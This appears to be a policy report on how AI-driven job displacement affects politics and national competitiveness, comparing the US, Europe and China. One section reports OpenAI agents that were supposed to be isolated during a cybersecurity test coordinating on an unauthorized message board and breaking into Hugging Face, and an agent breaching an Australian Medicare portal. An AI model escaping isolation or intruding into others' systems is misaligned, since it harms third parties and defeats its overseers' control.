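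Finally, power is relative, so Britain only had to handle disruption less badly than its main competitor, France. France had revolutions in 1789, 1830 and 1848, and in between it lost its most important rivalry, the one with Britain.

### The welfare state and the Cold War

Shapiro's example of successful adaptation is the West after 1945. Western governments insured people against unemployment, disability and old age, and paid for it with part of the gains from growth. In his view, this allowed them to compete with the Soviet Union for decades without constant crises at home. The Soviet system could mobilize people quickly, but it ruled by force and never won enough loyalty to adapt.

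Western Europe absorbed a large displacement of workers in these years. The share of French workers on farms fell from about three in ten around 1950 to about one in ten by the mid-1970s. Shopkeepers and farmers protested, and a movement of small traders won 52 seats in the French parliament in 1956, but it had almost disappeared within a few years. This is fairly good evidence that a democracy can survive rapid change in how people work.

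The welfare state's share of the credit is harder to determine. Western European output per person grew by about 4 percent a year between 1950 and 1973, and farmhands who could quickly find better jobs in the city needed little protection. Because growth and welfare provision rose together, we cannot separate their effects using the historical record.

Competition between great powers may also have produced some of the protection for citizens that Shapiro says helped to win it. The political scientist John Ruggie described the postwar system as "embedded liberalism," meaning open trade combined with freedom for governments to protect their citizens. In a chapter of *The Downfall of the American Order?* (Katzenstein and Kirshner, 2022), Mark Blyth argues that security policy and anticommunism drove the creation of the American-led order. Governments that feared communism had a strong reason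 to look after their workers.

The timing also fits Shapiro's argument poorly. Katzenstein and Kirshner date embedded liberalism from about 1947 to the early 1970s, but the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, after a decade in which Ronald Reagan and Margaret Thatcher had moved their countries back toward free markets. The United States, which led the Western side, had a less generous welfare state than most of its allies. The Western countries together were also far richer than the Soviet bloc from the start, so they might have won with less social protection. The Soviet collapse is stronger evidence for the other half of the argument, that a state can match its rival in rockets and nuclear weapons and still fall apart because its people no longer support it.

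### Robots and votes for the radical right

Modern elections make it easier to study how displacement leads to political reaction. In *We Were the Robots*, Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2019) studied 14 Western European countries between 1993 and 2016, when factories were installing industrial robots quickly. They estimated each person's exposure to robots from the jobs that people of the same age, sex and education had held in the same region before the robots arrived. The estimates therefore include young people who never got the factory job their parents would have had. To keep local conditions from biasing the results, they predicted each country's use of robots from how fast other countries were installing them.

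People more exposed to robots were more likely to vote for the radical right. Bocconi University, where the researchers work, reports a gap of 3.5 percentage points between people at the 75th and 25th percentiles of exposure. That is a large gap, since the radical right's average support in the sample was only about 5 percent. In the final version of the study, *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (2021), the result holds after controlling for hostility to immigrants, fear of losing status and exposure to globalization.

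Piero Stanig, one of the researchers, told PsyPost that the study documents one process among many, so it does not show that robots explain most of the radical right's growth. Studies of competition from Chinese imports find a similar reaction, and voters may not care much whether a machine or a foreign factory took their job. *How does AI automation impact workers’ political behaviour?*, which covers 26 European countries, offers early evidence about AI itself. It finds more support for the radical right in occupations that are more exposed to AI, though something else could explain the association.

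Exposure to robots brought left-wing parties no gains, even though they promise more help to people who lose their jobs, and it may have cost mainstream left parties votes. Anelli and colleagues suggest that voters had stopped believing promises of redistribution because governments were short of money and the main parties' economic policies had become similar. Stanig suspects that the decline of trade unions, which used to connect factory workers to the left, is part of the reason.

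Another explanation is that money does not replace what displaced workers lose. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, notes that welfare payments have not stopped these workers from turning to populists. He surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, and classified only about a quarter of workers as valuing their jobs mainly for the pay. Most people said they would leave their jobs for a guaranteed income equal to their salary, but one in five would stay even if offered 120 percent of it. The answers are hypothetical, and Google DeepMind, an AI developer that employs Jacobs, supported the survey. Still, the answers fit Shapiro's view that a basic income without a role in society would not be enough.

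But protection does seem to help. Albanese and colleagues (2022) and Crescenzi and colleagues (2020) found that voters were less enthusiastic about populists when redistribution made them more economically secure. These findings fit Jacobs' evidence if good benefits calm people who fear losing their income but do less for people who have lost their social standing. In that case, a government that wanted to prevent a backlash would need to offer new work as well as money.

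Votes for the radical right weaken a country only if they change what its government does. Manuel Funke, Moritz Schularick and Christoph Trebesch studied 51 left-wing and right-wing populist presidents and prime ministers since 1900. Fifteen years after a populist took office, output per person was about 10 percent lower than they estimated it would have been otherwise. Populists often come to power in countries that are already in trouble, so the researchers tried to allow for this by comparing each country with similar ones. The estimate is still uncertain, but it is the best available measure of the economic damage from a backlash.

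Britain's departure from the European Union shows how a modest shift in votes can have such an effect. Leave won by 51.9 to 48.1 percent, and would have lost if one voter in 50 had switched to Remain. Colantone and Stanig found that regions harder hit by Chinese imports voted more heavily to leave. The government's budget forecaster assumes that leaving will make the country about 4 percent less productive in the long run, though many Leave voters cared more about immigration or sovereignty than about income and may think leaving was worth it.

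## What AI has disrupted so far and how politics has responded

German unemployment quadrupled between 1928 and 1932. In the United States, where companies have been selling the most capable AI for four years, unemployment fell from 4.5 percent in November 2025 to 4.0 percent in November 2026, according to IndustryWeek's *November Jobs Report* (2026). The lower rate makes the job market look slightly better than it is, because the labor force also shrank. IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%* reports a decline of about 1.04 million people over the year, possibly because of retirements and tighter immigration. If they had all stayed in the labor force without finding work, unemployment would be about 4.6 percent, close to the rate a year earlier.

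Researchers looking for AI's effect on work have therefore concentrated on who gets hired, especially young people applying for their first office jobs.

### Fewer openings for young workers

The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with more than 26 million American workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) follows a fixed group of these firms, with 3.5 to 5 million employees, and ranks occupations by how much of the work a language model could help with. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the rest. The exposed occupations therefore had 19 percent fewer young workers than if they had kept pace with the others, up from a gap of 15 percent in July 2025.

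Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employers hired fewer young people in occupations exposed to AI but did not fire more of them. The losses were in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, and pay barely changed.

The total number of missing jobs is modest. About 57 percent of the young workers held exposed jobs in 2022, so the shortfall is about 12 jobs for every 100 young workers. People of that age make up less than a tenth of the sample, so even if AI caused the whole gap, the missing jobs would be little more than 1 percent of employment at these firms.

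Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused all of the relative decline in young people's employment in exposed occupations. Before adjustments, young people's employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell by about 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation halved the difference to 9 points, which was barely distinguishable from chance. The adjusted figure is hard to interpret. Demand for young graduates may have weakened for other reasons, but if AI is best at the things people learn in college, adjusting for education also removes part of AI's effect. The gap is also smaller in national surveys than in ADP's payroll data.

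If AI is responsible, hiring should have weakened further once AI agents could carry out whole tasks. Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, looked for this in 34.8 million job advertisements from 1,784 listed companies and their subsidiaries. They measured a company's exposure by how closely its share price followed the weekly growth in agent use on OpenRouter, a service offering access to hundreds of AI models. In the six months after Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0, a much more capable coding agent, in September 2025, growth in job advertisements was 4.73 percent lower at companies whose exposure was one standard deviation higher. There was no significant difference before the release.

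The decline was in junior positions, and advertised wages held steady. The measure of exposure is indirect, since share prices reflect what investors think agents will do, and OpenRouter handles only about 2 percent of the world's AI use. But the timing fits agents better than higher interest rates, which American companies had faced since 2022.

Borri and colleagues also found that the effect on hiring came mainly from closed frontier models. Exposure to agents running on open-weight models predicted little change. If that holds up, a country with the best AI also faces the disruption first, perhaps several months before a country that relies on open-weight models.

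A French study, *Après ChatGPT, moins d'embauches pour les juniors, quels risques pour l'avenir ?* (Bertheau, 2026), found a similar pattern. Since late 2022, hiring of people aged 21 to 29 on permanent contracts has fallen by 28.3 percent in the occupations most exposed to generative AI and by 7.5 percent in the least exposed, with no wave of layoffs.

### Studies that find little effect

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, used unemployment data from the American government's household survey to check whether young graduates were struggling to find their first jobs. They looked at June, July and August 2026, when new graduates look for work. Unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 rose in June, as it does every summer, but no more than in previous years. It also did not rise significantly compared with unemployment among older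 graduates or young people without degrees. Including graduates who wanted a job but had not been searching added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but there was still no significant increase over earlier summers.

This is compatible with the payroll findings. A graduate who fails to become a programmer may take a job in an occupation less exposed to AI, where employment of young people has grown, and would then count as employed. *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη ωθεί τη Γενιά Ζ προς τα τεχνικά επαγγέλματα*, an article on the Greek business site newmoney, reports that in the second quarter of 2026, 42 percent of recent American graduates worked in jobs that did not require a degree. But that share was also above 40 percent a decade ago, so AI can't be the main reason.

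Canadian data contradict the American pattern more directly. HeadTopics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* describes a Statistics Canada study of labor force surveys up to August 2026. In jobs with little exposure to AI, the hiring rate for people aged 15 to 29 fell from 4 to 3.3 percent after ChatGPT's release. In jobs where AI could more easily replace people, it fell only from 3.2 to 3 percent. Hiring in coding-heavy jobs fell from 2.5 to 1.9 percent, but it had been above 5 percent around 2020 and 2021. Tahsin Mehdi, one of the study's economists, suspects that firms overhired during the pandemic.

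*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) found that the risk of unemployment in exposed American occupations started rising in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release that November. The Bank of Canada dates the rise in risk for exposed workers from 2019 and attributes it mainly to greater difficulty finding work. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that by November 2022 exposed occupations were back to about where they had been before the pandemic, and that the gap between them and less exposed occupations kept widening long after interest rates peaked.

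The pandemic and interest rates make it hard to tell how much of the loss of white-collar jobs is due to AI. The Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, a group co-founded by a former US commerce secretary, estimate that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs, or about 4.5 percent, than expected from its growth between 2005 and 2019. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, report that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. April 2023 was only five months after ChatGPT's release, too soon for most companies to have reorganized around it, so other causes must explain at least the start of the decline.

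National studies in Denmark and the United States found no clear link between AI and total employment, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The report also cites evidence of damage in narrow markets. For example, writers on one freelance website were earning 5.2 percent less four months after ChatGPT's release.

AI has probably reduced hiring of young people in some office occupations in the United States and France, and the effect seems to have grown since agents arrived in 2025. The size of the effect is uncertain, and it has not noticeably raised unemployment. But most of this research covers a period when companies had barely started using agents. In Borri and colleagues' data, agents accounted for 8.5 percent of the text that OpenRouter's models processed in September 2025 and 76.8 percent a year later.

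### Call centers

Outsourcing has continued to grow in the Philippines, according to Sellers (2026) in *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*. Customer support was expected to be one of the first jobs AI would take, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said it would be "totally gone."

Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, puts worldwide call center employment 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. Employment has fallen year over year in each of the last eight quarters, the only such declines since 2009. The decline began in rich countries. In the middle-income countries the firm studied, only 10.8 percent of the workers who moved to other jobs reached better-paid work such as technical support or software, and half went to other service, sales or office jobs, usually for less money.

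The Philippine industry association nevertheless says that its members' contact centers and business service firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (The Straits Times, November 2026). That is growth of about 3 percent, based on the workforce of 2 million reported in Outsource Accelerator's *AI boom is growing offshore call centers, not shrinking them*. The association has an interest in making the industry look healthy, and its figure includes office work other than answering calls.

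Both figures could be accurate. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that labor is easier to trade between countries when AI helps with language. Companies may be moving support work from rich countries to the Philippines while needing fewer people overall. In that case, American support workers are losing jobs to Filipino workers partly because of AI, and may well blame foreign competition.

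The Philippines would be worse off if AI later took over those jobs too. Leicht argues in *Beware the Permanent Periphery* that countries without a frontier developer face the greatest risk, because they have no AI company to tax or regulate. Keeping AI out doesn't protect them, since foreign rivals can use it to undercut their firms.

### When AI agents break into other people's systems

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. A month earlier, an OpenAI agent had breached an Australian Medicare data portal, and the Australian government did not hear of it until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare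 breach* (Information Age, November 2026). Both organizations had to deal with break-ins by agents they did not control, and Australia builds no frontier models. The known damage is small so far. Australia's prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable." On November 16, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and the suit could make the company bear more of the cost.

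### What people think of AI

Americans are more worried about AI than their job statistics would suggest. *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative*, an opinion article published by Common Dreams in the fall of 2026, collects the main polls. The Pew Research Center reported in March that 50 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. In a Gallup poll that spring, 71 percent opposed building AI data centers in their area. Three in four told Reuters/Ipsos that AI companies do too little to prevent their products from causing serious harm. The article argues against the idea of an AI race and picks polls that support its case, but the pollsters are reputable.

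Pew's figure rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 52 percent by 2023 and has hardly moved since. Most of the rise came before AI could have cost many people their jobs, which suggests that people were reacting to what they expected or read about. Young people have since become more pessimistic about jobs. According to newmoney, 73 percent of Americans under 30 now tell Pew that AI will reduce the number of jobs, up 12 points in two years.

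People in China are far more positive about AI than Americans are. In a 2024 Ipsos poll of 32 countries, 83 percent of Chinese respondents said that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent of Americans. Ipsos warns that its Chinese sample is more urban and educated than the country's population. Respondents may also hesitate to criticize a technology their government promotes. These problems could explain some of the 44-point difference, but probably not all of it.

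Some American hostility to AI stems from distrust of government. Pew has found since 2007 that fewer than a third of Americans trust the federal government to do what is right most of the time. People who already distrust the government have little reason to believe promises that it will manage AI well.

### Data centers, lawsuits and a change of tone

By March 2025, local opponents had blocked $18 billion of American data center projects and delayed another $46 billion, according to Data Center Watch, which tracks such disputes. Residents mostly object to higher electricity bills, water use and noise, so the disputes are as much about land and utilities as about AI.

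Blocking a project in one place often just moves it. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against a large data center, and the developer went ahead with plans for the site outside the city's control. In Box Elder County, Utah, residents are fighting a project of 9 gigawatts, about the output of nine large nuclear reactors. Kevin O'Leary, the businessman behind it, replied that people who want China to lead should "just stop building data centers."

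Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, accusing it of presenting ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not (Tech Policy Press, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, October 2026). Florida had filed a similar suit in June. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections." The Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has also subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, and in late October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models (Axios, October 2026).

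These cases are about security and harm to users. Job losses play little part in them, perhaps because it is hard to sue over a job that an employer never advertised.

Over the same months, President Trump became more willing to talk about AI's risks but did not accept strict rules. On September 14 he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax," according to the Associated Press (September 2026). On October 4 he announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force," led by the director of national intelligence. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails," as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China (Reuters, November 2026). On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, November 2026).

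### Whether politics has slowed AI

Public anger has not yet slowed AI development much. Computing capacity is still growing fast, and the longest delay an American developer has announced is Anthropic's postponement of its next training run. Amodei said no incident had prompted the postponement, but it followed months of lawsuits and public resignations, which may have made it easier to justify.

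Governments have slowed the release of models more than their development, mainly for security reasons. Leicht describes an executive order that gave the US government exclusive access to frontier models for up to 30 days before their public release. The administration also used its export control powers in a dispute with Anthropic, temporarily cutting off global access to Claude Fable 5. A 30-day wait is about a seventh of the American lead over China. Developers can presumably keep using a model during the wait, so the delay mostly affects their customers.

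None of this has visibly weakened the American government. It gained more control over AI companies in 2026, and voters could push it to go much further. Leicht notes that Washington could tax the leading laboratories heavily, take them over or ban some kinds of automation. TechTarget's *World leaders confront AI layoffs; more in store for contact centers* reports that several other national, state and city governments were weighing milder rules in mid-2026 to slow the replacement of workers.

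## How the United States, Europe and China manage the disruption

Governments can handle the disruption AI causes by making rules that slow the replacement of workers, insuring people against lost income, helping them move to new jobs, or deciding industry by industry how fast to automate. The United States, the European Union and China combine these methods very differently. Michael Mazarr of RAND thinks such choices will affect national power more than the quality of a country's AI models will, partly because he expects many countries to have access to similar technology.

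### The strengths Mazarr looks for

Mazarr's argument about AI builds on an earlier RAND project for the Office of Net Assessment, the Pentagon's office for long-range strategy. A team spent 15 months reviewing histories, country cases and statistical studies. *The Sources of Societal Competitiveness* (Mazarr, 2022) lists seven traits that the team associated with success in long rivalries and gives a preliminary judgment of how the United States was doing on each.

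| Trait | What it means | The United States in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| National ambition and will | A drive to achieve and to shape the world | Weakening faith in the national project |
| Unified national identity | People feel they belong to one nation | Growing fragmentation |
| Shared opportunity | People can use their talents whatever their background | Slowing social mobility, rising inequality |
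| An active state | An energetic government that does not try to run everything | Some rising investment, many bureaucratic logjams |
| Effective institutions | Public and private bodies that work well | Still effective, but losing legitimacy |
| A learning and adapting society | Appetite for new ideas and willingness to act on them | High by world standards, but stagnating |
| Diversity and pluralism | Many kinds of people and several centers of authority | Resilient |

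In a June interview with RAND (2026), Mazarr illustrated the argument with Britain and France. Like Ding, he credits Britain's lead partly to its many engineers who experimented with inventions, and he adds that it had more private capital for new ventures. Britain then spent 50 to 75 years on reforms of child labor, workers' rights, the environment and politics, which shaped the technology's effects on society. His other main case is the Cold War, which he says the United States won because its society was more open and adaptable.

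*The Emerging Competitive Paradigm* (Mazarr, Dale-Huang and Sargent, 2024) reduces the requirements to two. A country has to lead in whatever creates wealth in its era, and it needs a social contract that suits the times, meaning an understood bargain about what citizens owe and receive. Britain met both conditions early on, and its share of world manufacturing rose from 1.9 percent in 1750 to 22.9 percent in 1880, but it later fell behind in mass production. Imperial Spain, the Ottoman Empire and the Soviet Union also failed to adjust to a new era, and the paper suggests that such failure is normal.

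One reason for caution is that the researchers already knew which countries had succeeded. Some of the traits may also be results of success, since people in a rising country easily believe in its destiny. Japan kept a strong national identity and sophisticated companies after 1990 and stagnated anyway. Mazarr and colleagues discuss Japan at length, call their framework a hypothesis, and say they cannot tell how strong a social contract has to be. Some of the supporting numbers are also hard to believe. For example, the 2022 summary includes an estimate that more social mobility could add 2 to 4 percentage points a year to growth, which would double or triple the American growth rate.

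Mazarr thinks AI could strengthen or weaken each trait. DeepSeek's model set off an outpouring of national pride in China when it appeared. But people may lose ambition if they let AI do their thinking or expect it to take their jobs. Citizens gain power over institutions when they use AI to win a dispute with a government office, and lose some when an AI system turns them down without explanation.

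In February 2026, RAND's *AI could determine national fates and reshuffle the deck of global power* summarized Mazarr's recommendations that governments build up their own AI expertise, spread AI skills, improve the information people receive, cut bureaucracy, and support uses of AI that widen opportunity. He doesn't expect Washington to do most of this. British reform came from shifting alliances of activists, aristocrats and cultural figures, and he wants American states, charities and companies to play that part. He would start with schools, which would try different ways of using AI over the next two to five years, collect data and keep what works.

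None of the five steps replaces the income of people who lose their jobs. That may be the program's largest gap, because they will probably need money before a five-year school experiment produces results.

### The United States

In The Ideas Letter, Shapiro describes the American approach as innovation without social insulation. Congress set aside $52.7 billion for chip manufacturing and research in 2022, but he finds no comparable effort to cushion workers. American unemployment insurance usually ends after 26 weeks, sooner in some states, and in a normal year fewer than a third of unemployed people receive it. Before the pandemic, the United States spent about 0.1 percent of GDP on retraining and helping people find work, compared with close to 2 percent in Denmark.

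Shapiro also wrote that Washington had made little or no effort to regulate AI. An executive order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Shapiro wrote that the order had banned state regulation, but a president cannot cancel state laws, and states have continued to act. In November 2026 California's motor vehicle department barred the robotaxi company Waymo from the state's freeways after its cars had entered construction zones, and Waymo paused freeway rides everywhere, according to Popa (2026), *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*.

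Federal agencies have also become more active, issuing subpoenas and getting early access to new models. But these measures deal with safety, security and consumer protection, and do not help workers who lose their jobs to AI.

The case for the American approach is that people need less insurance where jobs are plentiful. With unemployment at 4 percent, many laid-off workers can find another job fairly soon, and the United States became the richest large country with even less protection than it has now. The risk is that a fast shock could leave millions of people looking for work at once, with their benefits running out at the same time.

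### Europe

EU governments spent €3.3 trillion on social protection in 2023, or 19.2 percent of GDP, according to the Eurostat figures Shapiro cites. This makes Europe look better prepared for AI than it is, because more than half of the money goes to old-age pensions and only around 1 percent of GDP goes to unemployment benefits. The European Social Fund Plus, which pays for retraining and social inclusion among other things, has €142.7 billion for 2021 to 2027, or about €20 billion a year (0.12 percent of GDP). National governments also spend their own money on training.

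Europe has also moved furthest in regulating AI. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, bans some uses and imposes duties on companies that build or use high-risk systems, which include software for hiring and managing workers. But an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review (July 2026). European companies will have used such software for years before the main protections apply.

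Shapiro worries mainly that Europe protects people well but earns little from AI. If a German insurer automates its claims department with an American model, the German government pays the unemployment benefits while part of the savings goes to California. He concludes that Europe will stay stable but lose influence. He also describes Europe as slower to adopt AI, but official business surveys suggest the gap among firms is small.

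### China

Chinese officials try to control the pace of automation. Shapiro argues that they slow it where it would put many people out of work at once, and promote it in manufacturing, logistics, elder care and public administration, where an aging population leaves jobs unfilled.

On October 23, 2026, the State Council published guidelines that make this approach explicit. They contain 18 tasks in six areas, according to the state newspaper Global Times in *China issues guidelines to boost AI-driven job creation, mitigate employment displacement risks* (2026). Rai (2026) describes the measures in *What's inside China's 18-point plan to protect workers from AI job losses?* Officials should be cautious about AI in labor-intensive industries and give priority to using it in jobs that are dangerous or short of workers. Companies introducing AI on a large scale should set an "unemployment buffer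 period," in which they warn affected employees and help them retrain or find other work. In sectors that companies need permission to enter, projects that could eliminate many jobs should go through an employment-risk assessment.

Much of this is encouragement. Nothing in these accounts suggests that a company will face a penalty for skipping the buffer period, and local governments decide how to carry out the guidelines. They also have to meet the AI Plus targets for spreading AI quickly, so officials who have to choose between the two will probably favor the goal Beijing measures. Courts may matter more. In May 2026 a Chinese court ruled that a company broke the law by dismissing an employee because of AI, Reuters reported.

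Zhang Dandan, an economist at Peking University, told China Daily that the guidelines are an important change. Previously the government let technology advance and left the labor market to adjust, but now it wants to plan the two together. She thinks the timing is good because companies take a while to put new AI to use. But China starts from a weak position, with nearly one in five people aged 16 to 24 out of work.

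Shapiro's main example of Chinese pacing is the robotaxi. He wrote that the technology was ready in many cities, but the government had postponed a wide rollout, partly to protect millions of taxi and ride-hailing drivers. His account was accurate for only a few months. Wuhan residents protested in 2024 over fears that taxi drivers would lose their jobs, and regulators froze new permits late that year to calm the public, according to The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*. Regulators resumed issuing permits in early 2025.

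The next freeze on robotaxi permits, in April 2026, was about safety. On March 31 more than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis had stopped on the streets of Wuhan, leaving some passengers stranded in fast-moving traffic. Regulators ordered a review, finished it in late June and then gradually resumed issuing permits, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026). Shenzhen's government changed its rules so that it could consider opening the whole city to robotaxis. Pony AI reported 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September, a target of 3,500 by the end of the year, and new operations in Hangzhou and Chongqing in its third-quarter results, *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026).

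By late 2026, both China and the United States were restraining robotaxis mainly for safety reasons. American companies kept expanding during China's freeze, and Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026) counted six new US cities for the year. Shapiro's claim has not really been tested yet, because a few thousand robotaxis cannot threaten many of China's more than seven million licensed ride-hailing drivers. The test will come when safety is no longer a good reason to wait. That may be fairly soon, since Pony AI says insuring one of its newest robotaxis now costs about 40 percent as much as insuring a taxi with a driver.

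### Which tools help displaced workers

Shapiro recommends wage insurance, income floors and shorter working hours but offers no evidence on how well they work. Economists have studied several such tools, mostly for workers who lost their jobs to imports or recessions.

*Wage insurance* tops up the pay of someone who takes a worse-paid job after a layoff. Until 2022, an American program for workers hurt by trade paid people aged 50 or over half the difference between their old and new wages for up to two years, with a limit of $10,000. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) compares workers just above and just below the age cutoff, who were otherwise very similar. The eligible workers were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job in the next two years and earned about 26 percent more over four years. The paper calculates that the program paid for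 itself through higher tax revenue and lower unemployment benefits.

That is a strong result from a good design, but a Canadian experiment in the 1990s that offered a similar supplement to randomly chosen displaced workers raised full-time employment by only a few percentage points. The American program also covered only people whose new jobs paid less than $50,000 a year. An accountant whose pay fell from $120,000 to $70,000 would have received nothing, so a version for workers displaced by AI would need a higher limit, which would cost more.

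Retraining has a mixed record. In a large American experiment with the main federal job programs, local offices randomly offered some job seekers money for training. Two and a half years later, the offer had not raised their earnings, although one-on-one help from a counselor had. Programs that screen applicants carefully and train them for a particular local industry do much better. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2022) reviews randomized trials of such programs in which earnings rose by a little over a tenth to more than a third. These programs chose motivated low-wage workers, so they may not help laid-off professionals such as lawyers.

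Benjamin Hyman also studied retraining for American workers hurt by imports. Applications were assigned to government examiners almost at random, and some examiners approved them more readily than others, so he could compare similar workers who did and did not get help. Over ten years the approved workers earned about $50,000 more in total, but by the end of that period they no longer earned more per year. If AI makes new skills obsolete faster than trade did, the gain from retraining would fade sooner.

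Denmark combines easy firing with generous support, an arrangement often called *flexicurity*. Unemployed members of an insurance fund receive up to 90 percent of their former pay, below a fairly low cap, for up to two years, and must look for work and attend meetings or courses. *The Unequal Consequences of Job Loss across Countries* (Bertheau, Acabbi and colleagues, 2023) used the same method to compare laid-off workers in seven European countries. Danes and Swedes lost the least income, while Italians, Spaniards and Portuguese lost about three times as much. Spending on retraining and job search help predicted a good part of the difference, though with only seven countries other explanations are possible.

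In a Danish experiment in 2005 and 2006, authorities randomly assigned some newly unemployed people to earlier and more frequent meetings and courses. Half of them left unemployment within 11.5 weeks, compared with 14 weeks for the others. But Gautier, Muller and colleagues (2018) found that unemployed people in the same regions who were not in the program took longer to find work than before the experiment. Part of the gain therefore came from participants getting jobs that others would have gotten. This effect would probably be worse if AI reduced the number of job openings.

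Under *short-time work*, a company cuts everyone's hours instead of laying people off, and the government replaces part of the lost pay. Giupponi and Landais (2023) studied Italian firms during the recession after 2008, comparing eligible firms with similar ones that were ineligible. Short-time work saved many jobs while it lasted. Once the payments stopped, the workers were doing no better than comparable workers without it, and the subsidies had kept some people in weak firms when better ones could have hired them. Short-time work suits a temporary slump. If AI has permanently taken over the tasks, subsidizing the job mostly delays the worker's move to another one, unless the company uses the time to retrain people.

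All these tools protect people who already have jobs, but the clearest effect of AI so far is that companies hire fewer people aged 22 to 25. People who have never been hired cannot use wage insurance or work-sharing, and in the United States they usually cannot claim unemployment benefits either. Denmark pays recent graduates a reduced benefit, but that does not give them the experience of a first job. Subsidies for apprenticeships or first jobs might help more, and several European countries already have some.

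### Speed against stability

A country cannot get the gains from AI without some disruption, but the severity depends heavily on the speed of adoption. Suppose AI eventually takes over a tenth of a country's jobs. Over ten years, 1 percent of workers a year would have to find other work. American employers already lay off or dismiss about 13 percent of the workforce each year, so few people would notice the change. Over two years, 5 percent of workers a year would lose their jobs, and layoffs and dismissals would rise by almost two-fifths. This would put far more strain on the same unemployment offices and retraining programs.

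Protection can also slow adoption, depending on what the government protects. Laws that make firing expensive discourage companies from trying risky new methods. Bartelsman, Gautier and de Wind (2016) found that innovative, high-risk industries are smaller in countries where these laws are strict. Benefits for people who have lost their jobs do not impose this expense on employers. Denmark protects workers more than jobs, and its firms lead the EU in using AI.

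Strong protection did not keep robots out of Germany either. In 2023 German factories had 429 robots for every 10,000 workers, compared with 295 in American factories. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) found that robots reduced employment and wages in the American regions most exposed to them. Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021) used a similar method for Germany and found no overall loss of jobs, because services grew and many factory workers moved to new tasks with the same employer. However, factories hired fewer young people.

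Governments also have to pay for the protection. Suppose workers receive 60 percent of a country's income and pay 35 percent of it in tax, while owners of capital receive 40 percent and pay 20 percent. The government then collects 29 percent of GDP. If AI shifts a tenth of national income from workers to owners, tax revenue falls to 27.5 percent of GDP. The loss of 1.5 points is more than EU governments spend on unemployment benefits, and the economy would have to be about 5.5 percent larger to raise the same revenue as before.

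Governments could respond by taxing capital more, but companies can move profits more easily than workers can move house. Tørsløv, Wier and Zucman (2023) estimated that multinationals shift 36 percent of the profits they earn outside their home countries to tax havens. Governments have agreed on a minimum tax for large companies, but in January 2026 they exempted American multinationals from its main provisions. Shapiro doubts that international agreements will go much further, because every government wants to attract AI companies. He expects each country to require companies to pay tax there in return for access to its market. France, for example, could tax an AI company's sales to French customers even if the company moved its profits abroad. It already taxes some digital services this way, although the United States has threatened tariffs over such taxes.

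### Whether governments will still need consent

The adaptation account assumes that a government that fails its people will eventually suffer for it. AI could make this less likely. Governments have had to bargain with their citizens partly because they needed people to work, pay taxes and fight. If machines did most of this, rulers could ignore unemployed people more safely, as some oil-rich monarchies can. Mazarr and colleagues note that Saudi Arabia in effect has one social contract for its citizens and another for its guest workers, and that a bargain with only part of the population may be enough for stability.

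AI also makes people easier to watch. *National Power After AI* (2021), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, compares technological change to a change in the natural environment, which can turn a weakness into a strength. Railroads, for example, made a country's iron and coal more valuable. AI needs a lot of data, so it may benefit authoritarian states that already keep records on their populations. Shapiro cites an estimate that China had more than 200 million surveillance cameras by 2021, about one for every seven people.

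There is some evidence that this works. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) found that Chinese local governments bought more facial recognition systems after unrest. Good weather usually brings more protests, but it brought fewer where police had bought more of these systems. The companies that sold them also developed more new software afterward, including for private customers. For these companies, repression and innovation went together, contrary to Shapiro's argument.

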